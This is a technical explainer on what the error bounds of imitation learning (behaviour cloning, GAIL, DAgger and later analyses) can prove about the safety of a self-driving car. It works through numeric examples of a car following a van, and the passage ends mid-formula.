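# Safety guarantees for imitation learning in autonomous driving: what bounds on imitation error and demonstrator cost can prove

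## Learning to drive from demonstrations, and what a safety guarantee would say

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to behave like recorded demonstrations of a task done well. In autonomous driving, the recordings show people, or sometimes another program, steering and braking in traffic. Engineers do not have to define good driving, but they cannot easily predict how the policy, usually a neural network, will behave in situations missing from the recordings.

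Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained a small neural network on simulated road images to steer a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University using camera and laser range-finder input. A later version, described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, needed less than five minutes of training on a human driver's responses to learn to control a modified Chevy van. Imitation is still used to train much larger networks. *DriveDPO* (2025) reports that end-to-end driving models trained this way often produce trajectories that look human but are potentially unsafe.

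Theorists have answered part of that worry by proving that if a policy copies a driver closely enough, it cannot do much worse than the driver. How reassuring such a theorem is depends on what counts as copying closely and doing worse, and neither has an obvious meaning.

### One drive, step by step

A car is following a van on a motorway with a hard shoulder. Both travel at 30 metres per second, 45 metres apart. Ten times a second, the car's controller reads the state of the scene (positions, speeds, lane boundaries) and picks an action, which here is one acceleration along the road and another across it, so a 20-second drive has 200 decision steps. The number of steps is called the horizon, T.

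Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, write such a drive as a chain of states in which

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

Here aₜ is the car's action at step t, oₜ is what everyone else on the road does in the same step, and f is the physics that determines how the scene changes. Any braking by the van is part of oₜ. We also include in oₜ anything else the controller cannot foresee, such as a gust of wind, so we can treat f as known.

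A policy π gives, for each state s, the probability π(a|s) of each action a. The demonstrator is the driver whose behaviour the engineers recorded, and the imitator is the policy learned from the recordings. The recordings contain only states and actions, so they show that the driver eased off when the gap shrank to 40 metres, but not why.

To compare the demonstrator with the imitator, theorists suppose that the demonstrator minimises a per-step cost c*, the demonstrator's cost, which nobody else knows. This cost might be 1 for every step spent too close to the van and 0 otherwise, or it might also penalise harsh braking and late arrival. The total expected cost, vᴰ for the demonstrator and vᴵ for the imitator, is the sum of c* over the T steps, averaged over the many ways a drive can turn out. The cost gap is vᴵ − vᴰ.

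The proofs can leave the cost function unknown because they hold for every cost function, provided that no single step's cost exceeds some maximum, written ‖c*‖∞. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) uses rewards instead of costs and an infinitely long drive, in which a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps. There, 1/(1−γ) takes the place of T, so γ = 0.995 corresponds to 200 steps.

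### Where a driver spends the time

The proofs compare drivers by something like a timesheet. The occupancy distribution of a policy, ρ(s, a), is the share of a drive that the policy spends in state s taking action a, averaged over all the steps and over all the ways the drive can go. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built their method on this quantity, because it turns the expected cost of a policy into a plain weighted sum. For a drive of T steps,

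v = T × Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a),

with the sum running over all pairs of state and action. Two policies with the same timesheet therefore have the same expected cost, whatever the cost function is.

The simplest measure of how much two timesheets differ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome.

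The example of the car behind the van can be simplified to two states, "gap kept" and "too close", with actions left out. Suppose the demonstrator keeps the gap in 98% of steps and is too close in 2%, while the imitator keeps it in 95% and is too close in 5%. The total variation distance is ½ × (|0.95 − 0.98| + |0.05 − 0.02|) = 0.03. The sum is halved because it counts each shifted step twice, once in the state it leaves and once in the state it enters. Over 200 steps, the demonstrator is too close for 4 steps on average and the imitator for 10. If c* adds one unit for each of those steps, the cost gap is 6.

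A timesheet records the average share of time an imitator spends too close to the van, but not how that time is spread across drives. An imitator that is too close for 10 steps of every 200-step drive has the same 5% entry as one that drives perfectly in 19 drives out of 20 and is too close for the whole of the other. The two also have the same expected cost, though most people would not consider them equally safe.

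The imitation error, ε, can be any measure of how far the imitator is from the demonstrator, such as the total variation distance between their occupancy distributions. The same value of ε generally means different things under different measures.

### Copying the action, or copying the whole drive

Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to imitate. It fits a policy to the recordings by ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the output. In the version that Xu and colleagues analyse, this means choosing the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable. Training needs the recordings but no simulator, and Ho and Ermon note that behaviour cloning "requires no environment interaction at all".

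Behaviour cloning is weak because it scores the imitator only in states that the demonstrator visited. Suppose the recorded driver never let the gap fall below 35 metres. An imitator that brakes slightly late one time in a hundred will eventually reach a gap of 30 metres, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to err again. That next error takes it even further from the demonstrator's states, a problem called compounding error.

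Adversarial imitation tries to match the whole timesheet. GAIL, the method that Ho and Ermon introduced and still the standard one, repeats three operations:

1. The current policy drives, and the algorithm stores the states and actions that result.
2. A classifier, the discriminator D, trains to separate the imitator's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, with values near 1 for the imitator and near 0 for the demonstrator.
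3. The policy takes a small reinforcement-learning step with log D as its cost, which pushes it towards behaviour that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator.

If this succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than chance, and D equals one half everywhere. With an ideal classifier, the procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between the two occupancy distributions, which is zero only when they are identical. The imitator's late braking is now penalised during training, because the 30-metre gap occurs in its own drives but never in the demonstrator's.

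The drawback is that the policy has to drive repeatedly while it is still bad at driving, which for a car in traffic means using a simulator. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train their demonstrators from a known cost function. They tested it on nine simulated control tasks, none of them driving. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On Reacher, another of the tasks, behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. A driving simulator also has to include other drivers, whose behaviour is hard to simulate. Geiger and Straehle replay the recorded paths of the surrounding vehicles, so those vehicles never respond to the imitator. An imitation error that is small in such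 a simulator may therefore be larger in real traffic.

Neither method's objective includes a term that forbids collisions. A safety layer adds this prohibition as a last step between the policy and the car, replacing only actions outside the safe action set with ones inside it. An action belongs to the safe action set if at least one continuation after it avoids collision whatever other road users do within stated limits. Accelerating towards the van may cause no crash in the next tenth of a second and yet be unsafe, because full braking afterwards would come too late if the van stopped hard. Many designs also keep a verified fallback manoeuvre ready, such as an emergency stop, for when the search finds no new safe action. Engineers can train the imitator with the layer in place or add it only when the car goes into service. The second option, called a test-time-only constraint, is computationally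 much easier.

### Three statements that go by the same name

Researchers use "safety guarantee" for at least three claims about the drive behind the van. Each would guarantee something different and would need different checks before anyone relied on it.

Imitation learning leads most directly to a bound on the expected cost gap, vᴵ − vᴰ ≤ B, where B depends on the imitation error and the horizon. Averaged over many drives, the imitator does at most B worse than the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's own cost function c*. A passenger does not know c*, so she cannot work out how many crashes this allows. A gap of 6 units could mean six steps of following too closely, or a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collision to which c* assigns a cost of 600. A regulator gets a comparison with the recorded drivers, which is useful if their crash record is good, since even a perfect copy of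 them would crash as often as they did.

Many theorems of this type hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", a phrase that is easy to misread. In the version that Xu and colleagues prove for behaviour cloning from a finite set of recordings, the probability refers to the random sampling of the demonstrations, not to the chance of a crash.

Control engineers also work with expected costs. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety requirements into three levels. The lowest, at which a method only encourages safety, includes limits on the expected total of a constraint cost. The engineer picks this cost and can make it count collisions. The cost gap does not allow this, since nobody picks c*. But *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a limit on the average does not ensure that any individual trajectory is safe. *Enforcing Hard Constraints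 with Soft Barriers* (2022) similarly objects that such limits constrain the probability of reaching an unsafe state only indirectly.

A bound on that probability is a different type of claim, namely that the chance of a crash in one drive is at most δ. This is probably what most passengers think they are being promised. A regulator can multiply δ by the number of drives in a year and compare the result with the record of human drivers, after checking whether the bound applies per drive or per time step and which drives it covers. The middle level in Brunke and colleagues requires each constraint to hold with a given probability at each time step, and a 99.99% chance of safety at every step still permits a crash in up to 2% of drives that last 200 steps. The bound also applies only to the population of drives for which it was established, so a bound for dry motorways in daylight does not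 carry over to snow.

It also matters whether anyone has proved the figure or only measured it. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, trained a racing controller that runs without any safety layer, and cut the share of episodes with a constraint violation from 15% to 1%. Their theorem concerns the training states and rests on conditions that they say do not hold in racing, so the 1% is only a measured frequency. Measured frequencies are also weak evidence about rare events. Gao and colleagues give the rule that after n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. After fifty drives without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 5.8%. To support a claim of fewer than one crash in a million drives, a company would need about three million drives without a crash.

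The worst-case statement is that, under listed assumptions, no crash occurs at any step, whatever other road users do within the stated limits. It involves no probability. Geiger and Straehle prove a statement of this form: if the car has at least one safe action at the first step, their safety layer and its stored fallback manoeuvre keep it safe for the whole horizon. This gives a passenger the strongest assurance of the three statements, but only on drives where the assumptions hold.

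The guarantee therefore depends on its assumptions. Suppose the van can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared and the car can manage 6, after a delay of one step. If the van stops as hard as it can, it needs 56 metres and the car needs 78, which leaves 23 of the original 45 metres between them. If worn tyres limit the car to 4, it needs about 116 metres but has only 101, so it hits the van even though the proof is correct. The planning horizon must also be long enough. For a safety filter whose backup is braking, *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) requires a look-ahead longer than the stopping time under maximum braking, which for the car with good tyres is five seconds, or 50 steps.

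Some assumptions also narrow what "no crash" covers. In their experiments, Geiger and Straehle ignore vehicles once they are behind the car, because a driver is not to blame for being hit from the rear. This choice is common and defensible, but it excludes collisions that can still injure passengers. Gao and colleagues list other assumptions about the system itself, including fresh estimates of the state, computation that meets its deadlines, and a feasible alternative whenever the filter rejects an action.

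A regulator can ask how often each assumption on such a list fails. If at most one drive in 100,000 violates any of them, then the probability per drive of a crash of the kind the proof covers is at most one in 100,000. This turns the worst-case statement into a probability bound. Engineers can gather the evidence it requires by studying tyres, sensors and the braking of other vehicles separately, without analysing the neural network.

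The worst-case statement does not require the car to make progress, so a car that pulls onto the hard shoulder and stays there may satisfy it indefinitely. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving, and lists a tolerance for conservative behaviour among the conditions for using them. Only the cost gap reflects a failure to make progress, and only if the demonstrator's cost penalizes standing still.

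## What a small imitation error implies about cost

Four theorems turn a small imitation error into a bound on the cost gap. Each uses its own measure of that error.

To put the four on one scale, let the demonstrator's cost c* lie between 0 and 1 at every step. A drive of T steps then costs at most T, so an imitator's cost can exceed the demonstrator's by at most T. A bound of T or more is vacuous because it holds for every policy, including one that accelerates into the van. The figures below use a 100-second drive, so T = 1,000.

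### One mistake and everything after it

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the standard bound for behaviour cloning. Their ε is the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator in a state from the demonstrator's own drives, averaged over the T steps. An engineer can estimate it from recordings alone, by holding some back from training and counting disagreements. The demonstrator has to be deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. The theorem is then

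vᴵ − vᴰ ≤ T²ε.

To see where the square comes from, imagine the imitator and the demonstrator starting the same drive in identical traffic. As long as the imitator copies every action, both cars are in the same state and run up the same cost. Suppose the chance of a mistake is ε at each of these steps. The first mistake then comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹. After it, the car may be somewhere that no recording covers, so assume the worst, which is that all T − t + 1 steps from there to the end cost 1. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the possibilities:

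Tε + (T−1)ε(1−ε) + … + ε(1−ε)ᵀ⁻¹.

The factors (1−ε) are at most 1, so the sum is at most εT(T+1)/2, roughly half of T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other comes from the number of steps over which that mistake adds cost.

T²ε also accounts for mistakes that come early. Because ε is an average over the drive, an imitator that always gets the first of its 1,000 actions wrong and would copy the rest perfectly has an ε of 0.001. If that first mistake ruins the drive, the imitator incurs a cost of 1 at each of the 1,000 steps, for a total of exactly T²ε.

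For T = 1,000, the bound is vacuous unless ε is below one in 1,000. Lowering the bound to 10, the cost of one second of the worst possible driving, requires an ε of one in 100,000. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, confirming an ε that small would take about 300,000 independent test states with no disagreements, but successive states from one drive are far from independent.

Under the theorem, any difference from the demonstrator's action also counts as a complete error, even an acceleration of 1.01 metres per second squared instead of 1.00. A network that outputs real numbers will almost never match the demonstrator exactly, so its ε is close to 1 however well it drives. The bound is useful only when actions are grouped into a manageable number of bins.

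Human drivers do not always take the same action in the same state. Rajaraman and colleagues extend the bound to such demonstrators by replacing the error probability with the total variation distance between the demonstrator's and the imitator's action probabilities, again averaged over the demonstrator's states. The formula stays the same, but this ε shrinks much more slowly as recordings accumulate. With N recorded drives and |A| possible actions, it falls no faster than √(|A|/N), even with only one state to learn, whereas the error probability for a deterministic demonstrator falls like 1/N. For endless drives with discounting, Xu and colleagues find the same quadratic growth, in 1/(1−γ) instead of T.

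Ross and Bagnell built an example in which an imitator with error ε incurs an extra cost of order T²ε, so the T² factor cannot be improved in a bound that uses only this ε. However, Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that ordinary behaviour cloning has a cost gap of exactly zero on that example after one demonstration. The bad imitator is a possible policy, but training would not produce it. The example therefore does not establish a minimum extra cost for every learner.

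### Comparing the timesheets

Adversarial imitation aims at the occupancy distribution, and for it the bound takes three lines. Let ε now be the total variation distance between the imitator's occupancy distribution ρᴵ and the demonstrator's ρᴰ. Then

vᴵ − vᴰ = T × Σ (ρᴵ − ρᴰ) c*

≤ T × ‖c*‖∞ × Σ |ρᴵ − ρᴰ|

= 2εT‖c*‖∞.

The first line applies the weighted-sum formula for total cost to both drivers and subtracts. The second replaces every cost with the largest one and every difference with its absolute value. The third rewrites the sum as twice the total variation distance. Geiger and Straehle, who give this derivation, let c* depend only on the state, so they first delete the actions from both timesheets, which cannot increase the distance between them.

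The factor 2 is necessary if c* can be negative, for instance because it rewards progress. If costs run from 0 to a maximum, subtracting half the maximum from each cost lowers both drivers' totals by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. This halves the largest absolute cost, so the bound becomes εT‖c*‖∞, where c* is the original cost. The two-state example in the previous section meets this bound exactly, with a gap of 0.03 × 200 = 6.

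The derivation doesn't require the demonstrator to be deterministic or good, or mistakes to be reversible, because ε is measured on the imitator's own drives and so already includes the effect of compounding errors. For example, a behaviour-cloned policy with a per-step error of η on the demonstrator's states has left the demonstrator's path by step t with a probability of up to tη. Averaged over the drive, its occupancy distribution can therefore differ from the demonstrator's by about ηT/2. Substituting this distance, which itself grows with T, for ε in the linear bound gives ηT²/2, the behaviour-cloning result again.

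To measure this ε, an engineer therefore has to let the imitator drive, in a simulator or on a road, and compare where it goes with where the demonstrator went. Held-out recordings alone are not enough. Geiger and Straehle assume the distance is small, as it should be after successful GAIL training, and the bound starts from that assumption.

*How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of demonstrations needed to reach a cost gap of g in a problem with |S| states, leaving out constants and logarithms. Behaviour cloning needs |S|T²/g, and adversarial imitation needs |S|T²/g². The paper describes the second as worse, which is right for gaps smaller than one unit of cost per drive. For g = 0.1, adversarial imitation needs ten times as many demonstrations as behaviour cloning, but for g = 10 it needs a tenth as many. An engineer comparing only the exponents of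 T in the error bounds would have expected adversarial imitation to need fewer demonstrations in both cases.

### Asking the demonstrator again

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) addresses compounding errors by changing the training data. The algorithm, described by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, starts with ordinary behaviour cloning and then repeats a loop. The current imitator drives, though the demonstrator may take some of the actions in early rounds. The demonstrator labels every state visited with the action it would have chosen there. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the earlier data and trains the next imitator on all of it. If an imitator brakes late and stops 30 metres from the van, the next training set includes the demonstrator's response at that distance.

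The ε that matters here is the probability that the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator on the imitator's own states. The bound also needs a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards and drives to the end. (Later papers call it the recoverability parameter and write μ.) With these,

vᴵ − vᴰ ≤ uTε.

The proof compares a series of drives in which the imitator acts for the first k steps and the demonstrator acts for the rest. The cost is the demonstrator's when k = 0 and the imitator's when k = T. Raising k by one changes who acts at a single step, in a state the imitator reached on its own, and the demonstrator still drives afterward. This changes the cost only if the two would choose different actions at that step, in which case it adds at most u. Summing over all T steps bounds the imitator's extra cost by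 uTε.

The bound is tighter when u is smaller. If the imitator brakes late and the demonstrator could restore the gap in three seconds, u is about 30. But if the wrong action puts the car into the crash barrier, the demonstrator cannot recover in the remaining steps, so u is close to T and the bound returns to T²ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 30 in the first case and a vacuous 1,000 in the second.

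The definition of u uses the worst action available in any state that the imitator visits. In motorway traffic there is nearly always some swerve that would cause a crash, so u is large even for an imitator that never swerves. The definition could count only actions that the imitator takes with nonzero probability, since the proof needs no others, but someone would then have to show that the imitator never takes the fatal ones. Liu and colleagues also warn that recoverability often fails in risk-sensitive environments.

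Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a kart-racing game, where a kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it, so mistakes are easy to undo. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart trained with DAgger no longer fell off. The behaviour-cloned controller did not improve with more of the demonstrator's laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries.

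For the algorithm as a whole, the guarantee is uTε plus a constant, where ε is here the average error of the best single policy in the class over the states collected in all rounds. The training loss must be strongly convex and at least as large as the error probability, which is possible for a linear controller but generally not true of a deep network. The proof also requires on the order of uT rounds, up to logarithmic factors, or tens of thousands when u = 30 and T = 1,000.

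A human demonstrator also has to say what she would do while a half-trained policy is steering. Liu and colleagues point out that this is unsafe and produces poor labels, since she no longer feels the effect of her own actions. In their alternative, a teacher takes control whenever the imitator's action would add more than a threshold p to the total cost. If that happens at a share q of the steps, and ε is the imitator's remaining error on the states where the teacher stepped in, they prove a gap of at most pT + qεT². With p = 0.01, q = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the bound for 1,000 steps is 10 + 50 = 60. The bound can stay small even if some actions are disastrous, as long as they are rare. But the teacher has to estimate roughly what each action will eventually cost, which is difficult when c* is unknown.

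### Counting spoiled drives

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, for plain behaviour cloning, much of the trouble with large T came from averaging the error over steps. An error of 0.001 per step over 1,000 steps could describe an imitator that makes one mistake in every drive, or one that makes no mistakes in 999 drives and gets every action wrong in the thousandth. The bound of Ross and Bagnell has to cover the first imitator, whose cost gap could be 1,000, while the second imitator's gap cannot exceed 1.

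The cost gap can be bounded by counting the drives that contain any disagreement. Drives without one cost the same for both drivers, so if the total cost of every drive lies between 0 and R, the gap is at most R times the share of drives with a disagreement. This share is the same whether the demonstrator drives while the imitator only predicts its actions, or the reverse, because the two drives are identical up to the first disagreement. The proof can therefore move from the demonstrator's states to the imitator's without adding a factor of T.

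To control this share, Foster and colleagues train with logarithmic loss: the imitator pays −log π(a|s) for each recorded action, so it pays heavily for having thought that action unlikely. Added up over a drive, these payments measure how improbable the imitator finds the demonstrator's whole sequence of choices. Minimising them fits the distribution of entire drives. The error measure is the squared Hellinger distance between the two drivers' distributions over entire drives,

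D² = Σ (√p − √q)²,

where p and q are the probabilities of a particular drive under the two policies. D² runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no drive in common. For a deterministic demonstrator, the cost gap is at most 4R × D², whatever method trained the imitator.

With logarithmic loss and n recorded drives, they go on to prove that

vᴵ − vᴰ ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

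with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of recordings. Π is the set of policies that the training can choose from, and |Π| is their number. The conditions are that the demonstrator is deterministic, that its policy belongs to Π, that Π is finite, that the recordings are independent complete drives, that the training finds the policy in Π with the lowest logarithmic loss, and that the total cost of a drive stays between 0 and R. Foster and colleagues also have versions for infinite sets and for a demonstrator outside Π, with extra terms.

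T does not appear in the formula, but R and |Π| can both depend on it. If every step can cost 1, then R = T and the bound is linear in the horizon. R stays at 1 for drives of any length only if a drive can incur the cost at most once, as with a fixed penalty for missing the exit. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and with R = T the bound is quadratic again. Driving networks normally apply the same weights at every step, so log|Π| seldom grows this way in practice. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues lengthened the episodes, scaled the rewards so that the total stayed comparable, and found that the imitator's shortfall did not grow.

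Even a bound without an explicit T can be large, because it still depends on the size of the network, and that dependence is harder to avoid. A controller with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each can represent 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ policies, a number whose natural logarithm is about 11,000. With R = T and δ = 0.05, the bound stays vacuous until the engineers have recorded about 89,000 drives of 100 seconds each, or some 2,500 hours of driving. For a million parameters, they would need about 2.5 million hours. Counting bits is a crude measure of a network's flexibility, and a finer measure could greatly reduce these numbers.

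The bound is weaker when the demonstrator's choices vary in the same situation. Its leading term becomes proportional to √(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n), where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the cost. σ² is zero for a deterministic demonstrator and at most R². Halving the difference in cost now takes four times as many recorded drives, and if there is a cost at every step, the number of drives needed can again grow with T². This weaker bound probably applies to recorded traffic, because people do not brake identically each time they are the same distance from the car ahead, unless the variation has little effect on the cost.

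The requirement that Π contain the demonstrator's policy is doubtful for cars too. A driver may slow down because she has made eye contact with another driver, which the recorded state omits, so no function of that state can reproduce her behaviour. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) explores several sources of this mismatch experimentally. It credits interactive training with letting a learner recover from mistakes, because the learner sees the states its own driving leads to during training. Foster and colleagues mention misspecification as a practical consideration that their comparison with DAgger may leave out.

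Where their conditions do hold, that comparison is unusually clear because it states every method's guarantee in terms of the number of drives, n. With constants omitted and a cost of at most 1 per step, the older analysis of behaviour cloning gives T² log|Π|/n, DAgger gives uT log|Π|/n, and the new analysis gives T log|Π|/n. Behaviour cloning with shared parameters therefore has a guarantee at least as good as DAgger's whenever u is 1 or more. The older and new analyses cover nearly the same algorithm, so most of the improvement from quadratic to linear reflects a tighter proof rather than better driving.

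### The same imitator under all four bounds

With ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000 in each formula, the behaviour-cloning bound is 10,000, which is vacuous. The occupancy bound is 10, or 20 with the factor 2. DAgger's bound is 10u, which is vacuous once u reaches 100. The bound of Foster and colleagues, with D² = 0.01 and R = T, is 40. A single imitator generally has a different error under each measure, so these figures do not show that occupancy matching is a thousand times safer than behaviour cloning.

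A toy version of the drive behind the van shows this. The demonstrator always acts correctly, and c* charges 1 for each wrong action. At each step of normal driving, the imitator slips with a small fixed probability. A slip takes it to a state it has never seen, and it then acts wrongly until the end of the drive. The demonstrator would have recovered from the slip at once, so u = 1. With a slip probability of 1 in 10,000, the imitator acts wrongly for 48 of its 1,000 steps on average, so the true cost gap is 48. With a slip probability of 1 in 1,000, the gap is 368.

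| Bound | What ε measures | ε at one slip in 10,000 | Bound on the gap | ε at one slip in 1,000 | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell: T²ε | Wrong actions on the demonstrator's states | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.001 | 1,000 (vacuous) |
| Occupancy matching: Tε | Total variation distance between occupancy distributions | 0.048 | 48 | 0.37 | 368 |
| Ross and colleagues: uTε, with u = 1 | Wrong actions on the imitator's states | 0.048 | 48 | 0.37 | 368 |
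| Foster and colleagues: 4Rε, with R = T | Squared Hellinger distance between whole drives | 0.098 | 390 | 0.79 | 3,150 (vacuous) |

The two linear bounds in the middle rows are exact here only because they use a measurement of how often the imitator was lost when it drove. The quadratic bound needs only the recordings, and at one slip in 10,000 it overshoots the true gap by a factor of about two. The bound of Foster and colleagues overshoots by a factor of eight, mostly because of the conversion to Hellinger distance. Their simpler count of drives with any disagreement gives 95.

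If the example is changed so that even the demonstrator could not rescue the car after a slip, the true gap is still 48, but u rises from 1 to 1,000. The imitator's error on its own states drops from 0.048 to about 0.0001, because no action counts as an error once the car is beyond rescue. DAgger's bound is then 95, almost the same as the quadratic bound.

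## Limits on learning from demonstrations alone

An upper bound limits how badly a given imitator can do, but it does not show whether a different learner could do better with the same recordings. A lower bound addresses that question with a problem on which every learner in some broad class must do badly. The lower bounds below assume that the imitator's actions go straight to the car, with no safety layer to correct them.

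### States missing from the recordings

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any learner given N recorded drives, there is a problem with |S| states in which the expected cost gap is at least of order

|S|T²/N,

until it reaches the maximum of T. Unlike Ross and Bagnell's example, this one defeats every method. If the demonstrator is deterministic, behaviour cloning also achieves a gap of this order on every problem, so no other learner can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

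One of the |S| states in the construction is a wreck. For each other state and each step, a single correct action is drawn at random in advance. The correct action has zero cost, and the next state is then drawn afresh from a fixed distribution. Any other action has a cost of 1 and leads to the wreck, where every remaining step also has a cost of 1. The demonstrator always acts correctly, so its total cost is zero. One ordinary state comes up almost all the time, while each of the |S| − 2 rare states comes up with probability 1/(N+1) at any given step.

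At that frequency, N recordings miss a particular rare state at a particular step about 37% of the time (1/e). An imitator that reaches a missed state has to guess, and with |A| actions it guesses wrong with probability 1 − 1/|A|. Each step therefore has a chance of an unrecoverable mistake proportional to |S|/N, and adding up the cost of all the steps after the first mistake gives the factor T², as it did for behaviour cloning.

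Suppose there are 100 rare states and 10 actions, and engineers have recorded 100,000 drives of 1,000 steps each, or about 2,800 hours in total. The imitator then has a 0.00033 chance of wrecking the car at each step, and the car is wrecked for an average of 149 of the 1,000 steps. If the drives are twice as long, the car is wrecked for an average of 537 of the 2,000 steps.

Asking the demonstrator more questions, as DAgger does, does not improve this worst case. A learner that tries a wrong action lands in the wreck and learns nothing more on that drive, so its best plan is to follow the demonstrator, which only gives it the same kind of data as the recordings. Knowing how states follow from actions does help. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a learner that uses this knowledge and splits the recordings into two halves. It copies the demonstrator wherever the first half shows what to do,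 and elsewhere it chooses actions so that its predicted visits to states match those in the second half. With a deterministic demonstrator, its gap is at most of order |S|T³ᐟ²/N, and no learner can get below |S|T/N even with this knowledge.

Random variation in the demonstrator's choices makes little difference here. An imitator that reproduces the recorded frequency of each action has a gap of at most order |S|T² log(N)/N.

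The construction does not match driving well. In it, the correct action changes arbitrarily from step to step, so seeing a state at step 12 is no help at step 13. In real traffic, the right response to a van 40 metres ahead hardly depends on how long the drive has lasted. A network that uses the same weights at every step avoids one factor of T, as in the bound of Foster and colleagues. It can also generalise from similar scenes to an unfamiliar one, which is impossible in the construction. The construction's rare states are more realistic, since many traffic situations each occur only once in a very large number of drives, and any finite set of recordings will miss some of them.

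### How a steering error grows

In steering, an imitator can guess from similar cases, which the construction rules out. A driver who corrects a drift of 20 centimetres will correct one of 21 centimetres in nearly the same way. But steering angles vary continuously, so the imitator's choice is nearly always slightly wrong, and its safety depends on whether those small errors later grow or shrink.

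Let e(t) be the imitator's sideways distance from the demonstrator's path at step t, and let η be the new error added at each step. The factor λ describes how the car and the imitator's steering together change a deviation that already exists:

e(t+1) = λe(t) + η.

This example uses η = 0.02 metres and an initial deviation of zero. With λ = 0.9, the imitator removes a tenth of its deviation at each step, and the total stays below 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 metres however long the drive lasts. With λ = 1, the errors add up to 1 metre after 50 steps, or five seconds. With λ = 1.05, the deviation after 50 steps is about 4.2 metres, more than the width of a motorway lane. Better copying gains little time in this last case, since cutting η to a tenth only delays the 4.2-metre deviation from step 50 to step 96.

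Engineers can estimate η from the recordings by comparing the imitator's actions with the demonstrator's along the demonstrator's path. The recordings contain much less information about λ, which depends on how the imitator responds after it leaves that path.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a strict definition of a system in which deviations die out. Run two copies of the system from states s₁ and s₁′ with different action sequences. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, always,

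‖sₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁′‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖s₁ − s₁′‖ + C Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖aₖ − aₖ′‖,

with the sum running over steps k from 1 to t. Every difference, in the starting state or in an action, fades at a geometric rate. A system is open-loop stable if this holds when the actions are fixed in advance, and closed-loop stable if it holds while a driver reacts to the state and a and a′ are disturbances added to the driver's actions.

If the imitator's own closed loop is stable and the cost changes no faster than the state and action do, the cost gap is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the imitation error, with no factor of T. Here the imitation error is the average distance between the two drivers' actions on the demonstrator's states, summed over the drive, and L is how steeply the imitator's action changes with the state. It is difficult to make the imitator's loop stable using only recordings of the demonstrator's.

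### Two systems with the same recordings

One might expect that a system which is stable by itself, and stable with the demonstrator at the wheel, would also be stable with a close copy of the demonstrator. Simchowitz and colleagues refute this with a pair of systems that the recordings cannot tell apart. Each has two deviations, p and q, and with one choice of the paper's parameter they change as follows when nobody intervenes:

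System A: p becomes 1.4p + 0.6q, and q becomes −0.6p + 0.2q.

System B: p becomes −0.9p + 0.6q, and q becomes 0.2q.

Both systems are stable. In system A, p would grow on its own, but it drives q negative, and q pulls p back. The demonstrator can add a correction to each deviation. In the recordings, q shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step, and the demonstrator keeps p at zero by adding −0.6q to it.

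An imitator that copies this correction also removes q's stabilizing effect on p. From then on, p is multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in system A or by −0.9 + a in system B, where a is the strength of the imitator's own response to p. The demonstrator knows which system it is driving and cancels p at once, with a = −1.4 in A or a = 0.9 in B, but the imitator has never seen that response. Its best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes the size of p grow by a factor of 1.15 per step in either system. After 50 steps, the initial deviation is about 1,080 times as large. Both systems would have stayed stable if the imitator had done nothing, although it would then not have been imitating the demonstrator.

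The full construction also needs something to push p away from zero. Half of the drives start in a separate region where the correct action is a curved function of the state, and n recordings determine that function only to within an error εₙ. A learner can therefore reach an imitation error of order εₙ on the demonstrator's states. But for any learner that returns a "simple" imitator, some problem in the family has a cost gap of at least

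C₂ × min{1.05ᵀεₙ, 1/(ML²)}.

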